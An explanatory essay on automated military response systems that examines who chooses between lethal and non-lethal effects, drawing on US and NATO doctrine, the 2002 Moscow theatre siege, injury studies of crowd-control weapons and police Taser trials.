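# Lethal and non-lethal effects in automated military response systems, and who chooses between them

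## Automated response systems and the points where the effect is chosen

An automated military response system detects a threat and responds to it, with machines carrying out some or all of the steps. Armies put such systems around bases and along borders, and navies use them to stop incoming missiles. Depending on what the system carries, it may kill or injure a person, wreck a drone or jam a radio signal. Often someone other than the operator on duty chooses the effect. A designer or a purchasing office may have chosen it years before.

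Most automated response systems go through roughly five steps, though some combine two of them: detecting, classifying, deciding whether to respond, choosing an effect, and acting. For example, a sensor on the fence around a military base registers movement on the outer side at night. A camera turns toward the spot, and software compares the shape in the picture with the kinds it can recognise, such as a dog, a person or a vehicle, and labels it a person. The next step is to decide whether to respond at all, which is difficult because a lost shepherd and a man with wire cutters look much the same on a thermal camera. If there is to be a response, its effect must be chosen, perhaps between a tear gas round and a burst of machine-gun fire, before the turret behind the fence fires.

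Soldiers call the sequence "detect-to-engage", or the kill chain, and machines have done large parts of it for decades. The former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, starts the American history in May 1943, with an air-dropped torpedo that steered itself toward the sound of German submarines. From the late 1950s SAGE, a computer network for continental air defence, turned radar reports into tracks and showed its operators which defences were in range, and the operators gave the order to engage. Patriot and Aegis, the missile defence systems that the US Army and Navy introduced in the 1980s, both have an automatic mode for raids too large for people to handle. In this mode the system selects targets and fires at them while an operator watches and can override it. CAPTOR, a deep-water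 mine from 1979, needed no operator once a crew had laid it and switched it on. It ignored ships on the surface and released a homing torpedo when it detected a sound that matched a hostile submarine.

Work's list of tasks that the US military has handed to machines includes finding, identifying and ranking targets and timing the shot, but not choosing between kinds of effect. CAPTOR allowed no such choice because the mine held only a torpedo. Whoever specified the torpedo had chosen the effect in advance for every submarine that would pass.

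### Effectors, effects and targets

The effector is the part of the system that acts on the target, such as a gun, tear gas launcher, jammer or laser. The effect is what it does to the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on targeting, defines an effect broadly as a change in the target's physical or behavioural state, so making an intruder turn back counts as an effect, as does incapacitating one. An engagement is one use of an effector against one target.

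Lethal and non-lethal describe a weapon's effect, while kinetic and non-kinetic describe how it works. People often confuse the two distinctions. Kinetic force works by impact or blast, and non-kinetic force by anything else, such as gas, sound or jamming. The Joint Chiefs of Staff keep the distinctions separate in their advice on joint fires, where planners combine kinetic and non-kinetic fires to achieve lethal and nonlethal effects. A rubber bullet, for example, is kinetic and non-lethal, while nerve gas is non-kinetic and extremely lethal. Someone who knows only that a base has bought a non-kinetic system therefore can't tell whether it will kill anyone.

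Targets are either people or equipment, which military writers call materiel targets. The word "lethal" doesn't suit weapons used against materiel well. A cannon that destroys an unmanned drone is plainly kinetic, but it kills nobody unless the wreckage hits someone.

NATO doctrine and the United States differ on who can be a target. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's targeting manual, defines a target as any person or thing against which lethal or non-lethal capability can create a physical or psychological effect, which includes the lost shepherd. The United States has entered a reservation and counts only an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary, which the shepherd does not. Under the American definition, a system that engages the shepherd because of an error at the classifying step has engaged someone who was never a target.

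In a system with a human in the loop, nothing fires until a person acts. The Pentagon defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and engage targets without further input from an operator (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes systems that an operator supervises and can override. The definition doesn't depend on what happens to the target, so a turret that fires tear gas on its own is as autonomous as one that fires bullets, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomy covers both.

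The same hardware can also count as autonomous or not, depending on how it is used. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American arms company Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each attack. Whether the fence turret is autonomous may likewise depend on a standing order rather than on its hardware.

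### "Non-lethal" does not mean that nobody dies

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Executive Agent for Non-Lethal Weapons (NLW), and NLW Policy* (2013), known as Directive 3000.03E, gives the official American definition of non-lethal weapons. They are weapons "explicitly designed and primarily employed to incapacitate targeted personnel or materiel immediately", while minimising deaths, permanent injuries and unwanted damage to property or the environment. The department intends their effects to be reversible, meaning that the target can function again as it did before. The department's *Non-Lethal Weapons* page, which uses the newer title "of War" for officials, still lists this directive.

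NATO's definition of non-lethal weapons, adopted on 13 October 1999, covers weapons designed to incapacitate or repel people "with a low probability of fatality or permanent injury", or to disable equipment with little undesired damage.

Neither definition requires zero deaths, and the omission is deliberate. The Department of Defense's first directive on the subject (1996) states that non-lethal weapons need not have "a zero probability of producing fatalities or permanent injuries", and NATO's policy has almost the same sentence. The 2013 directive adds that these weapons "do not, and are not intended to, eliminate risk". Under the 1996 directive, a non-lethal weapon should cause significantly fewer deaths and permanent injuries than physically destroying the same target would. Under NATO's policy, it should cause significantly fewer than conventional lethal weapons would in the same circumstances.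 Neither NATO nor the current American directive sets a numerical limit.

The American glossary also allows for serious injury. It defines a permanent injury as physical damage that restricts someone's work or other activities for the rest of their life, so a broken leg that heals does not count. A separate category, significant injury, covers anything that needs at least a first responder's care, including resuscitation. Weapon developers have to try to keep both kinds rare, but a weapon may still officially be non-lethal if its gas canister hits the man at the fence on the head and puts him in hospital for a month.

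The US Department of Defense's definition of non-lethal weapons excludes cyber operations and jamming, even when they stop something without hurting anyone. A jammer that brings down a drone is therefore not a non-lethal weapon under this definition. NATO planners use a wider term, intermediate force capabilities. *Developing a NATO Intermediate Force Capabilities Concept* applies it to everything beyond presence but below the lethal threshold, including non-lethal weapons, cyber and electronic warfare, information operations and "other effectors".

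Both policies also keep lethal force available. Under the American directive, having non-lethal weapons creates no obligation to use them and no higher standard for the use of force, and commanders keep their full right of self-defence. NATO's wording is nearly identical. So mounting a gas launcher on the fence does not commit the guards to trying gas first, unless someone decides that they must at this particular fence.

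### Five points at which somebody can fix the effect

The company that designs and builds the turret makes the earliest such decision, because it determines what the mount can carry and what the software can recognise. American designers, according to Work, have used this power to restrict autonomous weapons. They code a library of approved target types into the weapon, and if nothing in the library matches, the weapon does not attack. The Department of Defense requires developers of non-lethal weapons to study thoroughly what the weapon does to a human body before anyone uses it in operations, partly so that a commander can later judge whether it suits the task. Its separate instruction on human effects places this study in the development stage.

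The purchasing office makes the next choice. Many mounts accept more than one effector, and the office picks which to install. It can also decline to buy a weapon at all. In the years after the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers developed and successfully tested LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon that could search 62 square miles for missile launchers and destroy whatever matched its library. According to Work, the Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high.

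The commander sets limits on how the buyer's equipment may be used, usually through rules of engagement, which are orders stating when troops may act and with what force. At the fence, these rules might permit gas only after a spoken warning, or rule out gunfire near a gate that villagers use. The commander can also require a person to approve every shot.

The operator, if there is one, is the fourth to choose the effect, and the only one of the four who can see the man at the fence. The operator can use any effector that the earlier decisions have left available, and can always hold fire.

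The system may instead select the effect by a rule in its software, such as gas for a person on foot and the gun for a vehicle that does not stop. The software applies the rule at the moment when an operator would otherwise choose, but a programmer at the supplier wrote it earlier, or an officer entered it as a setting when the system was installed. Whoever writes the rule has to imagine a shepherd and a man with wire cutters in advance, and find a feature that a camera can measure and that distinguishes one from the other.

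Early choices limit later ones. If the buyer equips a turret only with tear gas, the commander cannot order it to shoot to kill, the operator cannot do so in a panic, and the software cannot select that option. If the buyer equips it only with a machine gun, an operator who would have used gas on someone who might not be a threat must either shoot or let him approach. A turret that carries both leaves the most choice to the commander, the operator or the programmed rule.

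In the tear gas example, the turret could still kill someone even though the buyer removed its lethal option, and the official definitions allow for this. The base also still has a lethal option, because guards with rifles can run to the fence. American policy lets them fire if the rules of engagement permit it.

### How planners match means to effects

Armed forces faced the choice between lethal and non-lethal effects before they had automated turrets, and they have a standing procedure for making it. Joint Publication 3-60 defines targeting as selecting and ranking targets and "matching the appropriate response to them". In the US system, the commander is supposed to choose the effect, with a staff doing the matching. The manual is the clearest account of who makes this choice, although it mainly covers planned attacks rather than guard duty, where self-defence and the rules of engagement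 mostly determine the response.

The procedure is a cycle of six phases. It opens with the joint force commander, the officer in charge of a force that may come from several services, who states the objectives and which effects are wanted where: delay here, suppress there, destroy somewhere else. The staff then work out which targets bear on those objectives. In the third phase, capabilities analysis, they match means to targets in four steps:

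1. They look for the target's vulnerabilities.
2. They assign capabilities to those vulnerabilities, and the manual tells them to consider lethal and nonlethal ones alike.
3. They strike out pairings that are not feasible. A lethal weapon might work perfectly well against a target in a country where the force has no authority to use lethal means.
4. They estimate the consequences of each pairing that is left, including harm to civilians and the diplomatic trouble that might follow.

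Weaponeering is the calculation of how much of a particular lethal or nonlethal means is needed to achieve the desired effect. In the fourth phase, the commander approves, changes or rejects the resulting target list. Units then plan and carry out the missions, and the results are assessed in the last phase.

The choice of effect comes before the choice of weapon, and the Joint Chiefs warn staffs against basing targeting decisions on which weapons are available. A commander who wanted to keep people from crossing the fence with as few deaths as possible might get a proposal for floodlights and a second fence along with the tear gas. A turret with a single effector reverses this order because the weapon is already fixed, and the only remaining decision is whether to use it.

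A case from Afghanistan in the same manual shows how early the choice can be made, even with people involved throughout. In the Sami Ghar mountains in 2003, the staff of an American-led task force marked a target for a lethal strike and then searched for it. Civil affairs teams put out radio broadcasts telling civilians to keep away from the area, which the manual counts as part of the nonlethal effort. On the night of 16 September, intelligence sources located the target outside a remote village. The task force estimated the likely collateral damage, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target, got clearance and attacked, killing eight. The crew had to confirm that they had the right people, but the staff had chosen a lethal strike before the search began.

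It is less clear how evenly staffs weigh lethal and nonlethal means in practice. In *Integrating Lethal and Nonlethal Effects*, Salas (2017), a US major writing for an inter-service bulletin, complained that the joint force had historically concentrated on physical effects and that its targeting method had not caught up with its capabilities. The 2018 edition of the manual added material on estimating nonlethal effects. Officers still train in matching means to targets. Under the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), students spend two hours pairing assets with targets and then brief their recommendations for achieving the desired effects. One reason for any tilt toward destruction may be that it is easy to check. A crater is visible at once, whereas the Joint Chiefs note that a nonlethal effect can take days, weeks or even months to appear.

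For targets that appear without warning, the manual has a faster version of the procedure, with the steps find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. These steps closely resemble what happens at the fence. The effect is chosen in the "target" step, after identification and before anyone fires. Where time is very short, the manual recommends doing as much of the coordination and decision making as possible beforehand. An intruder can get over a fence in seconds, so an automated turret is set up with nearly all of this work already done.

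The Joint Chiefs' manual does not allow "a mechanistic or numeric process" alone to determine whether to authorise a strike that may kill or injure civilians. A turret that selects gas or gunfire by a stored rule relies on such a process alone, so any human judgment about the shepherd has to be written into the rule before he reaches the fence.

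## The Moscow theatre siege and the harm done by non-lethal weapons

NATO and the US Department of Defense accept that non-lethal weapons will sometimes kill, but their policies give no figure for how often. In Moscow in October 2002, a gas meant to put people to sleep during a hostage rescue killed roughly one in seven of the hostages. The operation didn't use an automated system, but the officers in charge chose one effect in advance for everyone in the building, much as the buyer of a turret with a single effector does for everyone who approaches the fence it guards.

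Most of what is known about the siege comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), a judgment on complaints by survivors and relatives of the dead. On the evening of 23 October 2002, more than 40 armed Chechen separatists seized the Dubrovka theatre during a musical. They held over 900 people for three days and demanded that Russian troops leave Chechnya. Eighteen suicide bombers sat among the audience. Experts from the FSB, the Russian security service, later put the explosives at about 76 kilograms of TNT equivalent, enough to kill or seriously injure most people in the hall.

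Between about 5 and 5.30 on the morning of 26 October, security forces pumped a narcotic gas into the auditorium through the ventilation system. Within ten minutes most people in the hall were unconscious. A special squad stormed the building and shot most of the suicide bombers where they lay, and nobody set off the bombs.

Russia has never published the formula of the gas. The FSB said only that it was a mixture based on derivatives of fentanyl, a strong opioid that doctors use as a painkiller and anaesthetic. The best chemical evidence comes from *Analysis of Clothing and Urine from Moscow Theatre Siege Casualties* (2012), by Riches, Read and colleagues. They tested clothing from two British survivors and urine from a third survivor at a British defence laboratory. One shirt had traces of carfentanil and remifentanil, two relatives of fentanyl, and the urine contained a breakdown product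 that probably came from carfentanil. They could not determine the proportions of the mixture.

Counts of the hostages and the dead differ. The Russian investigation counted 912 hostages and attributed 125 deaths (14%) to the assault. Klotz, Furmanski and Wheelis (2003), in *Beware the Siren’s Song*, used an early figure of 127 deaths among 750 hostages (17%). A later review, *Fentanyl and its derivatives*, reports 979 hostages and 130 deaths (13%), 125 of them from the gas.

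### Why the hostages died

The Russian investigators blamed a combination of stress, thirst, lack of sleep, stale air and immobility, and concluded that the gas had not directly caused the deaths. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this. The judges found it "unthinkable" that 125 people of different ages and states of health had died almost simultaneously from earlier illnesses. Nobody had died of the conditions in the hall during the previous three days. The court held that the gas was a primary cause of a large number of the deaths.

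Opioids kill mainly by suppressing breathing. Martin Furmanski, a toxicologist who gave evidence for one of the families, explained that they also make the neck and tongue go limp, which can block the airway, especially in someone sitting upright. The hostages had been sitting in theatre seats. Mark Wheelis, a microbiologist who reported for the same family, thought that even an otherwise safe sleeping gas would have killed some of them this way. Both men had already published their case against such weapons with Klotz, so they were not neutral, but their account of how opioids work is standard.

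The Russian government told the court that it had calculated the dose for an average person. That was too little for some of the hostages, who stayed awake and walked out by themselves. Those who fell unconscious kept inhaling the gas. The mass evacuation began at about seven o'clock, at least an hour and twenty minutes after the gas was released, and the court never received an explanation for the delay. *Fentanyl and its derivatives* reports that some of the hostage-takers were in places where the gas was thinner, others put on gas masks, and their shooting prolonged the operation, which may partly explain the delay.

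Rescuers then laid many of the unconscious hostages on their backs, which left them at risk of choking on their tongues or on vomit. Many hostages travelled to hospital in city buses. One bus had a single paramedic, without drugs or equipment, for 22 people, and other buses had no medical staff.

The medical services had prepared for an explosion. Hospitals had called in surgeons rather than toxicologists, and heavy vehicles waiting to clear rubble got in the way of the ambulances. Nobody had told the ambulance crews about the gas, probably because the FSB feared a leak, and many worked out from the symptoms that they were dealing with opioids. Supplies of naloxone, the standard antidote, ran short in places. About 60 of the dead had no trace of treatment on their bodies or in their files. One hospital received 213 patients in half an hour, while the hospital next to the theatre, which had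 prepared at least 300 beds, admitted 89.

It is uncertain how many of the dead a better rescue would have saved. Exact times of death exist for only 60 of them, and 49 of those died at eight o'clock or later, when the evacuation was almost over. The European Court of Human Rights inferred that a fairly large number had left the hall alive. Several senior health officials maintained that knowing about the gas would not have changed the treatment. But some of them had organised the rescue, and many of the doctors who had worked outside the theatre disagreed.

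The court ruled that Russia had not violated the right to life by using the gas. It reasoned that the bombs were a real danger, that the gas made an explosion less likely, and that the gas left the hostages "a high chance of survival", which depended on the rescue. But it found that Russia had violated the right to life by preparing the rescue badly, and again by failing to investigate it properly. The judges did not think they had to decide whether the gas was lethal force or a non-lethal weapon.

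The number of deaths from the gas depended partly on people who had no say in choosing it and did not know it had been chosen. A crisis team under a deputy head of the FSB ran the operation. Officials later destroyed the team's working papers, and the court could not establish when the team had decided on gas or how long it had considered the side effects. If a turret released a similar gas at a remote fence at night, there would probably be nobody nearby with naloxone.

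### How a sleeping gas becomes a lethal one

Klotz and colleagues wrote their paper within months of the siege to find out whether such a death toll was typical. They used a simple model of doses and concluded that it was.

A drug acts by attaching to receptors in the body. In the model, one type of receptor causes incapacitation and a different type causes death. Klotz and colleagues assume that the share of people whom the drug incapacitates is about the same as the share of the first receptor that it occupies, and they treat deaths in the same way with the second receptor. This gives two formulas:

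share incapacitated = A / (A + ED50)

share killed = A / (A + LD50)

ED50 is the dose of a drug that incapacitates half the people exposed to it, and LD50 is the dose that kills half. Dividing LD50 by ED50 gives the drug's safety margin, which pharmacologists call the therapeutic index.

Suppose that a drug's ED50, the dose that incapacitates half of the people exposed, is 1 unit. A dose of 1 unit then leaves half the room awake, which is too many if one of them is holding a detonator. A dose of A units incapacitates a fraction A / (A + 1) of people, so incapacitating 99% takes 99 units. Suppose also that the drug is exceptionally safe, with an LD50, the dose that kills half, of 1,000 units. At 99 units it kills 99 / (99 + 1,000) of the people in the room, or 9%. Most of the dose is needed only for the few people who are hardest to put to sleep, but everybody inhales it.

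No known anaesthetic comes close to a safety margin of 1,000. According to Klotz and colleagues, sedatives and anaesthetics typically have margins of 5 to 10 and rarely above 20. The American military's office for non-lethal weapons had a target for chemicals of incapacitating 98% of people and killing fewer than 0.5%. In the model, that takes a margin of about 9,750. Some fentanyls appear to reach such figures in rats, where carfentanil has a margin of 10,000 for pain relief. But unconsciousness takes a far higher dose than pain relief, and opioids suppress breathing much more strongly in primates than in rats. For sufentanil, another fentanyl, the margin for making a human unconscious is barely above 1.

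Conditions in the field push the dose higher. A drug that has to work before anyone can react requires a higher dose than one that can take several minutes. Gas also spreads unevenly, and people in an enclosed space keep inhaling it until someone carries them out, which by the paper's estimate can raise the dose to ten times what the planners intended. At that dose, even a drug with a margin of 10,000 would kill 9%. The attackers also have a reason to use too much, because using too little puts their own side in danger.

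The 9% figure deserves some caution because it depends heavily on how steeply the effects rise with the dose, and the model's curves are very shallow. If the response is steeper, so that A, ED50 and LD50 all enter the formulas squared, about 10 units are enough to incapacitate 99% of people, and the exceptionally safe drug kills only about 1 person in 10,000. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that threshold effects could steepen the curves. They argue that differences between people in a real crowd, which may include children and the sick, flatten the curves by more, but they offer no measured slopes for such a crowd. For existing drugs, both formulas predict many deaths. With a margin of 20, the steeper formula gives about 20% deaths and the original gives 83%.

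The Moscow siege does not confirm the model either. Opioids seem to cause both sleep and death mainly through the same type of receptor, though perhaps through different subtypes of it, so one of the model's assumptions may not hold. And if the safety margin in humans is close to 1, then by the formulas the gas should have killed nearly everyone it put to sleep. Klotz and colleagues call the actual toll "mercifully low". Medical treatment presumably kept it down, but steeper curves might also explain some of the difference.

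*“Nonlethal” Chemical Weapons*, in Issues in Science and Technology, estimates 10 to 20% deaths from these drugs, but it cites the same model, so it is not independent support. The International Committee of the Red Cross reaches a similar conclusion without a model in *Toxic Chemicals as Weapons for Law Enforcement*. It describes sedation, unconsciousness and death as effects of the same chemicals at different doses, and finds no technical dividing line between incapacitating agents and lethal ones. Even without the treaty limits on such agents, a buyer could not make a sleeping gas non-lethal by choosing the right product, because nobody can control how much of it each person inhales.

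### Rubber bullets, tear gas and a heat beam

Doctors have published much more about rubber and plastic bullets. For *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings* (2017), Haar, Iacopino and colleagues searched the literature from 1990 onwards and found 26 usable studies. Nineteen used existing records, four followed patients as they came in, and three were small case series. The studies covered 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 had permanent disabilities.

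The severity of injuries depended heavily on where the bullet struck and on the type of bullet. Injuries to the head and neck accounted for about half of the deaths. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 ended in permanent blindness, while only 7 of 738 injuries to arms and legs left a lasting disability. Projectiles that contained metal, such as steel balls with a thin coat of rubber, caused 237 of the 300 permanent disabilities.

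Fifty-three deaths among 1,984 people is a little under 3%, but this is not the chance of dying after being hit by a rubber bullet. One study was a forensic series of 17 cases, all fatal. Another, from a small hospital in the Gaza Strip, had one death among 612 patients. A third covered 154 people with eye injuries, all of whom had a permanent disability. Someone who went home with a bruise would be unlikely to appear in any of these studies. Haar and colleagues did not pool the results statistically because the studies were too different, and they warn that the data do not allow a precise estimate of how common such injuries and deaths are. Calculating a rate per shot would also require the number of rounds fired, but armies keep their data on these weapons confidential, and police records are often incomplete or closed to the public.

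Under most protocols, police are supposed to fire from a safe distance and aim at the legs. Eight of the studies found either that the shooter had been closer than recommended or that distance had affected the severity of the injury. The projectiles become inaccurate at longer distances, and several studies describe injuries to bystanders. A designer could program a minimum range into a turret, which would help prevent injuries from firing too close but not injuries to bystanders from inaccurate fire at longer distances.

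More recent medical studies have added cases but not the missing rate. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021) describes 14 patients who came to one hospital within 48 hours during the protests after the death of George Floyd. The review *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* reports a long and still growing series of eye injuries from a weapon that fires several projectiles at once. It suggests that underreporting of the risks may have helped to keep such weapons in use.

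Tear gas appears to be much less deadly than the Moscow gas, which acted on the brain. It irritates the eyes, skin and airways, and Klotz and colleagues give its most common form, CS, a safety margin of over 10,000. The systematic review *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control* found 31 studies from 11 countries, covering 5,131 people injured by tear gas or pepper spray between 1990 and 2015. Two of them died and 58 had permanent disabilities. About three quarters of the injuries were minor, and 8.7% were severe enough to need professional medical care. The canisters and other projectiles that carry the gas were more dangerous than the gas, causing 231 injuries, of which 27% were severe, including head injuries and loss of sight. For a turret, the choice between a spray and a launcher may therefore affect the harm as much as the choice of chemical.

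The Active Denial System, an American heat beam, comes closest to having a known injury rate per use. It emits millimetre waves that heat the outermost layer of the skin, and the pain makes people move away. The US military has tested it on volunteers in more than 13,000 exposures and reports two injuries that needed medical treatment, or about one in 6,500. But the volunteers expected the beam and could step out of it, which someone who is injured or stuck in a crowd at a gate might not be able to do.

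### Comparison with rifles and shells

Klotz and colleagues cite death rates for ordinary weapons from military medicine. In combat, firearms kill about 35% of the people they hit, shells 20% and grenades 10%. Poison gas in the First World War killed about 7% of its casualties. The Moscow gas, at 13 to 17%, falls between grenades and shells.

The setting also affects these rates. A 1999 review in the *BMJ* by Robin Coupland and David Meddings found that wars usually leave at least two people wounded for every one killed, but that the dead could outnumber the wounded when victims could not move or were in a confined space. The hostages in Moscow were both immobile and confined.

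These percentages have different denominators, so comparing them can mislead. The rate for firearms is a share of the people hit, while the rate for the Moscow gas is a share of everyone in the theatre, including those who walked out. The rate for rubber bullets is a share of the people whose injuries were included in a medical study, and the rate for the heat beam is a share of exposures, most of which caused no lasting harm. Studies of civilians in war use other measures. *Violent Deaths of Iraqi Civilians, 2003–2008* gives an average of two civilians killed per gunfire incident, but counts only incidents in which gunfire killed at least one. The survey *Prevalence, causes and outcomes of war-related civilian injuries* found that 13.8 of every 1,000 residents of Tigray, in Ethiopia, suffered a war injury in the first eight months of the war there. That figure depends on the amount of fighting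 as well as the weapons used.

Someone choosing a weapon to guard a fence would want to know the average harm it does per engagement, including engagements where it misses. Nobody has published that figure for most of these weapons.

### Harm per use and number of uses

Even a reliable figure for harm per engagement would not be enough to compare two systems. A system's harm profile is a fuller description that covers who gets hurt, how badly, how often, and how many of them by mistake. An invented example shows why it should include the number of uses.

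Suppose an army guards one stretch of fence with a gun and a similar stretch with a non-lethal launcher, and each use of either weapon hits one person. The gun fires 10 times a year. It hits the wrong person one time in ten and kills a third of the people it hits. The launcher fires 200 times a year because the guards are more willing to use it. They are also less careful with it, so it hits the wrong person one time in five. It kills 1 in 300 of the people it hits and seriously injures 1 in 20. The last column of the table shows the same launcher with 1,000 uses.

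| Invented figures | Gun, 10 uses | Launcher, 200 uses | Launcher, 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3.3 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Serious injuries | 6.7 | 10 | 50 |
| People hit by mistake | 1 | 40 | 200 |
| Deaths among people hit by mistake | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

(The table counts everyone who survives a bullet as seriously injured.)

At 200 uses, the launcher causes far fewer deaths than the gun, somewhat more serious injuries, and 40 times as many mistakes. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs a death against needless injuries to a few dozen people. At 500 uses, the launcher kills as many people hit by mistake, such as the lost shepherd, as the gun does. At 1,000 uses, it no longer causes fewer deaths overall.

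The break-even point depends on how deadly the weapon is. Each use of the launcher is a hundred times less likely to kill than a shot from the gun, so the guards can use it up to a hundred times as often before it causes more deaths. If the launcher instead released a gas that killed 14% of the people exposed, as in Moscow, it would cause more deaths than the gun after about 24 uses.

The designer and the buyer largely determine the harm per use, and they can test for it before anyone installs the system. The number of uses depends on the commander's rules, the operator's caution and the threshold in the software, and is known only once the system is in service. The 200 uses in the example are an assumption. Police trials of Tasers offer some evidence on whether people who carry a non-lethal weapon use force more often.

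## The Taser trials and whether a non-lethal option replaces lethal force

Guards who have both a gun and a non-lethal launcher may use the launcher on people they would otherwise have shot, but they may also use it on people they would otherwise have talked to or left alone. In the hypothetical fence example, 200 uses of the launcher cause about as many deaths as two uses of the gun, so adding the launcher reduces deaths only if it prevents more than two of the gun's ten uses a year.

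The best evidence on how people behave when they have both lethal and non-lethal options comes from police forces that have introduced Tasers. A Taser is a handheld weapon that shoots two darts on thin wires and sends a current through them, locking the target's muscles for a few seconds. Police officers use force often enough for researchers to count it, and they usually have to report it on a form. A police chief can also give Tasers to some shifts or ranks but not others, which creates a comparison group.

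The results only partly apply to soldiers. A police officer usually has to get close enough to arrest someone, and is allowed to shoot only to stop a serious threat. A soldier on guard may just need the person to go away, and in a war is allowed to shoot an enemy fighter who isn't threatening anyone at that moment.

*The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) uses a simple model to explain why a Taser can replace both milder and harsher force. An officer making an arrest weighs the time it will take, the risk of injury on either side and the risk of being disciplined. Without a Taser, the officer talks to people who barely resist, grapples with those who resist more and shoots at the most dangerous. Using a Taser is less likely than firing a gun to kill someone or lead to a disciplinary hearing. It also exposes the officer to less danger than grappling and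 may be quicker than talking. Police researchers call the temptation to skip the talking "lazy cop syndrome". The model can't predict how often Tasers will replace gunshots and how often they will replace conversation.

### More force in London and Chicago

*The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial conducted when the City of London Police first gave Tasers to frontline officers. Between June 2016 and June 2017, the researchers randomly chose 400 shifts to include an officer with a Taser and compared them with 400 shifts without one. They counted how often officers used any kind of force, from handcuffing to CS spray. Officers carrying a Taser used force 48% more often than officers on the comparison shifts, and their colleagues on the same shifts who had no Taser used it 19% more often.

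Taser use accounts for very little of this increase. According to the University of Cambridge, where Ariel works, officers drew the Tasers nine times in the year and fired them twice. Ariel and his colleagues attribute the increase to the "weapons effect", the idea that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. They think suspects became hostile when they saw the Taser, and officers responded with more force. The psychologist Leonard Berkowitz first reported the weapons effect in 1967, after a laboratory experiment in which people gave electric shocks with a rifle in the room.

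In support, the researchers point out that assaults on officers doubled from three to six while complaints from the public fell from nine to five, which suggests to them that the police did not start the trouble. But nine coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as three and six about half the time, so the doubling could be chance. The 48% increase is based on much more data, but another possible explanation is that officers stepped in more readily because they had a Taser to fall back on. Ariel and his colleagues recommend keeping Tasers out of sight, and a second trial that did this would help separate the two explanations, because suspects could not react to a weapon they had not seen.

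Officers on the comparison shifts in London were unarmed, so the trial can't show whether Tasers replace guns. Chicago's police carry guns, and their records cover a much longer period. Until March 2010 only sergeants and field training officers there had Tasers. The department then issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in every car. In late 2012 it bought a new model and retrained everyone who carried a Taser, adding material on health risks and officers' legal liability. Ba and Grogger compared patrol officers with the sergeants and field training officers, who had Tasers throughout.

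| Incidents per 100 officers per month | January 2005 to February 2010 | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to December 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol officers, Taser | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Patrol officers, firearm | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Patrol officers, all force | 2.59 | 3.12 | 2.63 |
| Sergeants and trainers, Taser | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| Sergeants and trainers, all force | 1.62 | 1.87 | 2.03 |

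In the first two and a half years, use of force rose by 0.53 incidents per 100 officers per month among patrol officers and by 0.25 among sergeants and trainers. Ba and Grogger treat the difference of 0.28, an increase of just over 10%, as the effect of the Tasers, although the result is only marginally significant. Patrol officers used the Taser far more than before and used other kinds of force only slightly less.

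After the retraining, the same method gives a fall of about 14%. This figure is less convincing because patrol officers were using almost exactly as much force as before 2010, and the estimated fall comes from an increase among sergeants and trainers. Ba and Grogger have to assume that patrol officers without Tasers would have increased their use of force in the same way. The two groups moved in parallel before 2010, but the retraining also changed the sergeants' behaviour, so they were no longer an unaffected comparison group.

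Still, Taser use roughly halved in both groups at about the time of the retraining. Officers kept their Tasers, but the department had told them more about what the weapon could do to people and how using it could affect their own legal position. Ba and Grogger conclude that training appears to matter, though they can't measure its effect separately because no group missed the retraining.

Patrol officers benefited more clearly than the people they arrested. The share of patrol incidents in which an officer was injured fell from 32% to 25%, while the share in which a civilian was injured hardly changed. The records leave out most encounters that officers settled by talking or with a light hold, so they can't show directly how often officers used a Taser when they would otherwise have talked.

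Simple before-and-after counts from other American forces show no consistent pattern. The Washington State Patrol recorded 269 uses of force in the year before it adopted Tasers and 469 in the year after. Incidents also rose sharply in Orlando but fell in Austin. Changes in crime could explain any of these changes.

### Whether Tasers prevent shootings

The clearest evidence that a Taser can replace a gun comes from a training exercise with the Las Vegas police. Researchers randomly gave Tasers to half of 64 officers and put them all through acted scenes. In the most dangerous scene, a man outside a school lifted a cinder block over his head and advanced on the officers. Of the 32 officers without a Taser, 17 fired their guns, compared with 7 of the 32 with a Taser. When a suspect only raised his fists, officers with a Taser used pepper spray and batons less than those without. When a driver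 refused to put his hands on the car, having a Taser made no difference to what officers did.

The researchers chose a cinder block so that officers could consider using something other than a gun. Many people whom police shoot are holding guns themselves, and a Taser is a poor defense against a gun. The officers also knew that nobody would really hit them. The exercise therefore probably overstates how many real shootings a Taser would prevent.

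In Chicago, Ba and Grogger found no significant change in firearm use in either period. The published version, *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms* (2019), states more firmly that wider access to Tasers did not lead to a decrease. The 2018 figures are less certain. Officers used firearms in only 733 of 36,112 recorded incidents, so any effect is hard to detect. For the years after the retraining, the 95% range around the estimate runs from a fall of more than three quarters to a rise of about a fifth, which includes a reduction as large as the one in Las Vegas. The range for the first period does not include such a reduction, because it excludes a fall of more than about a sixth.

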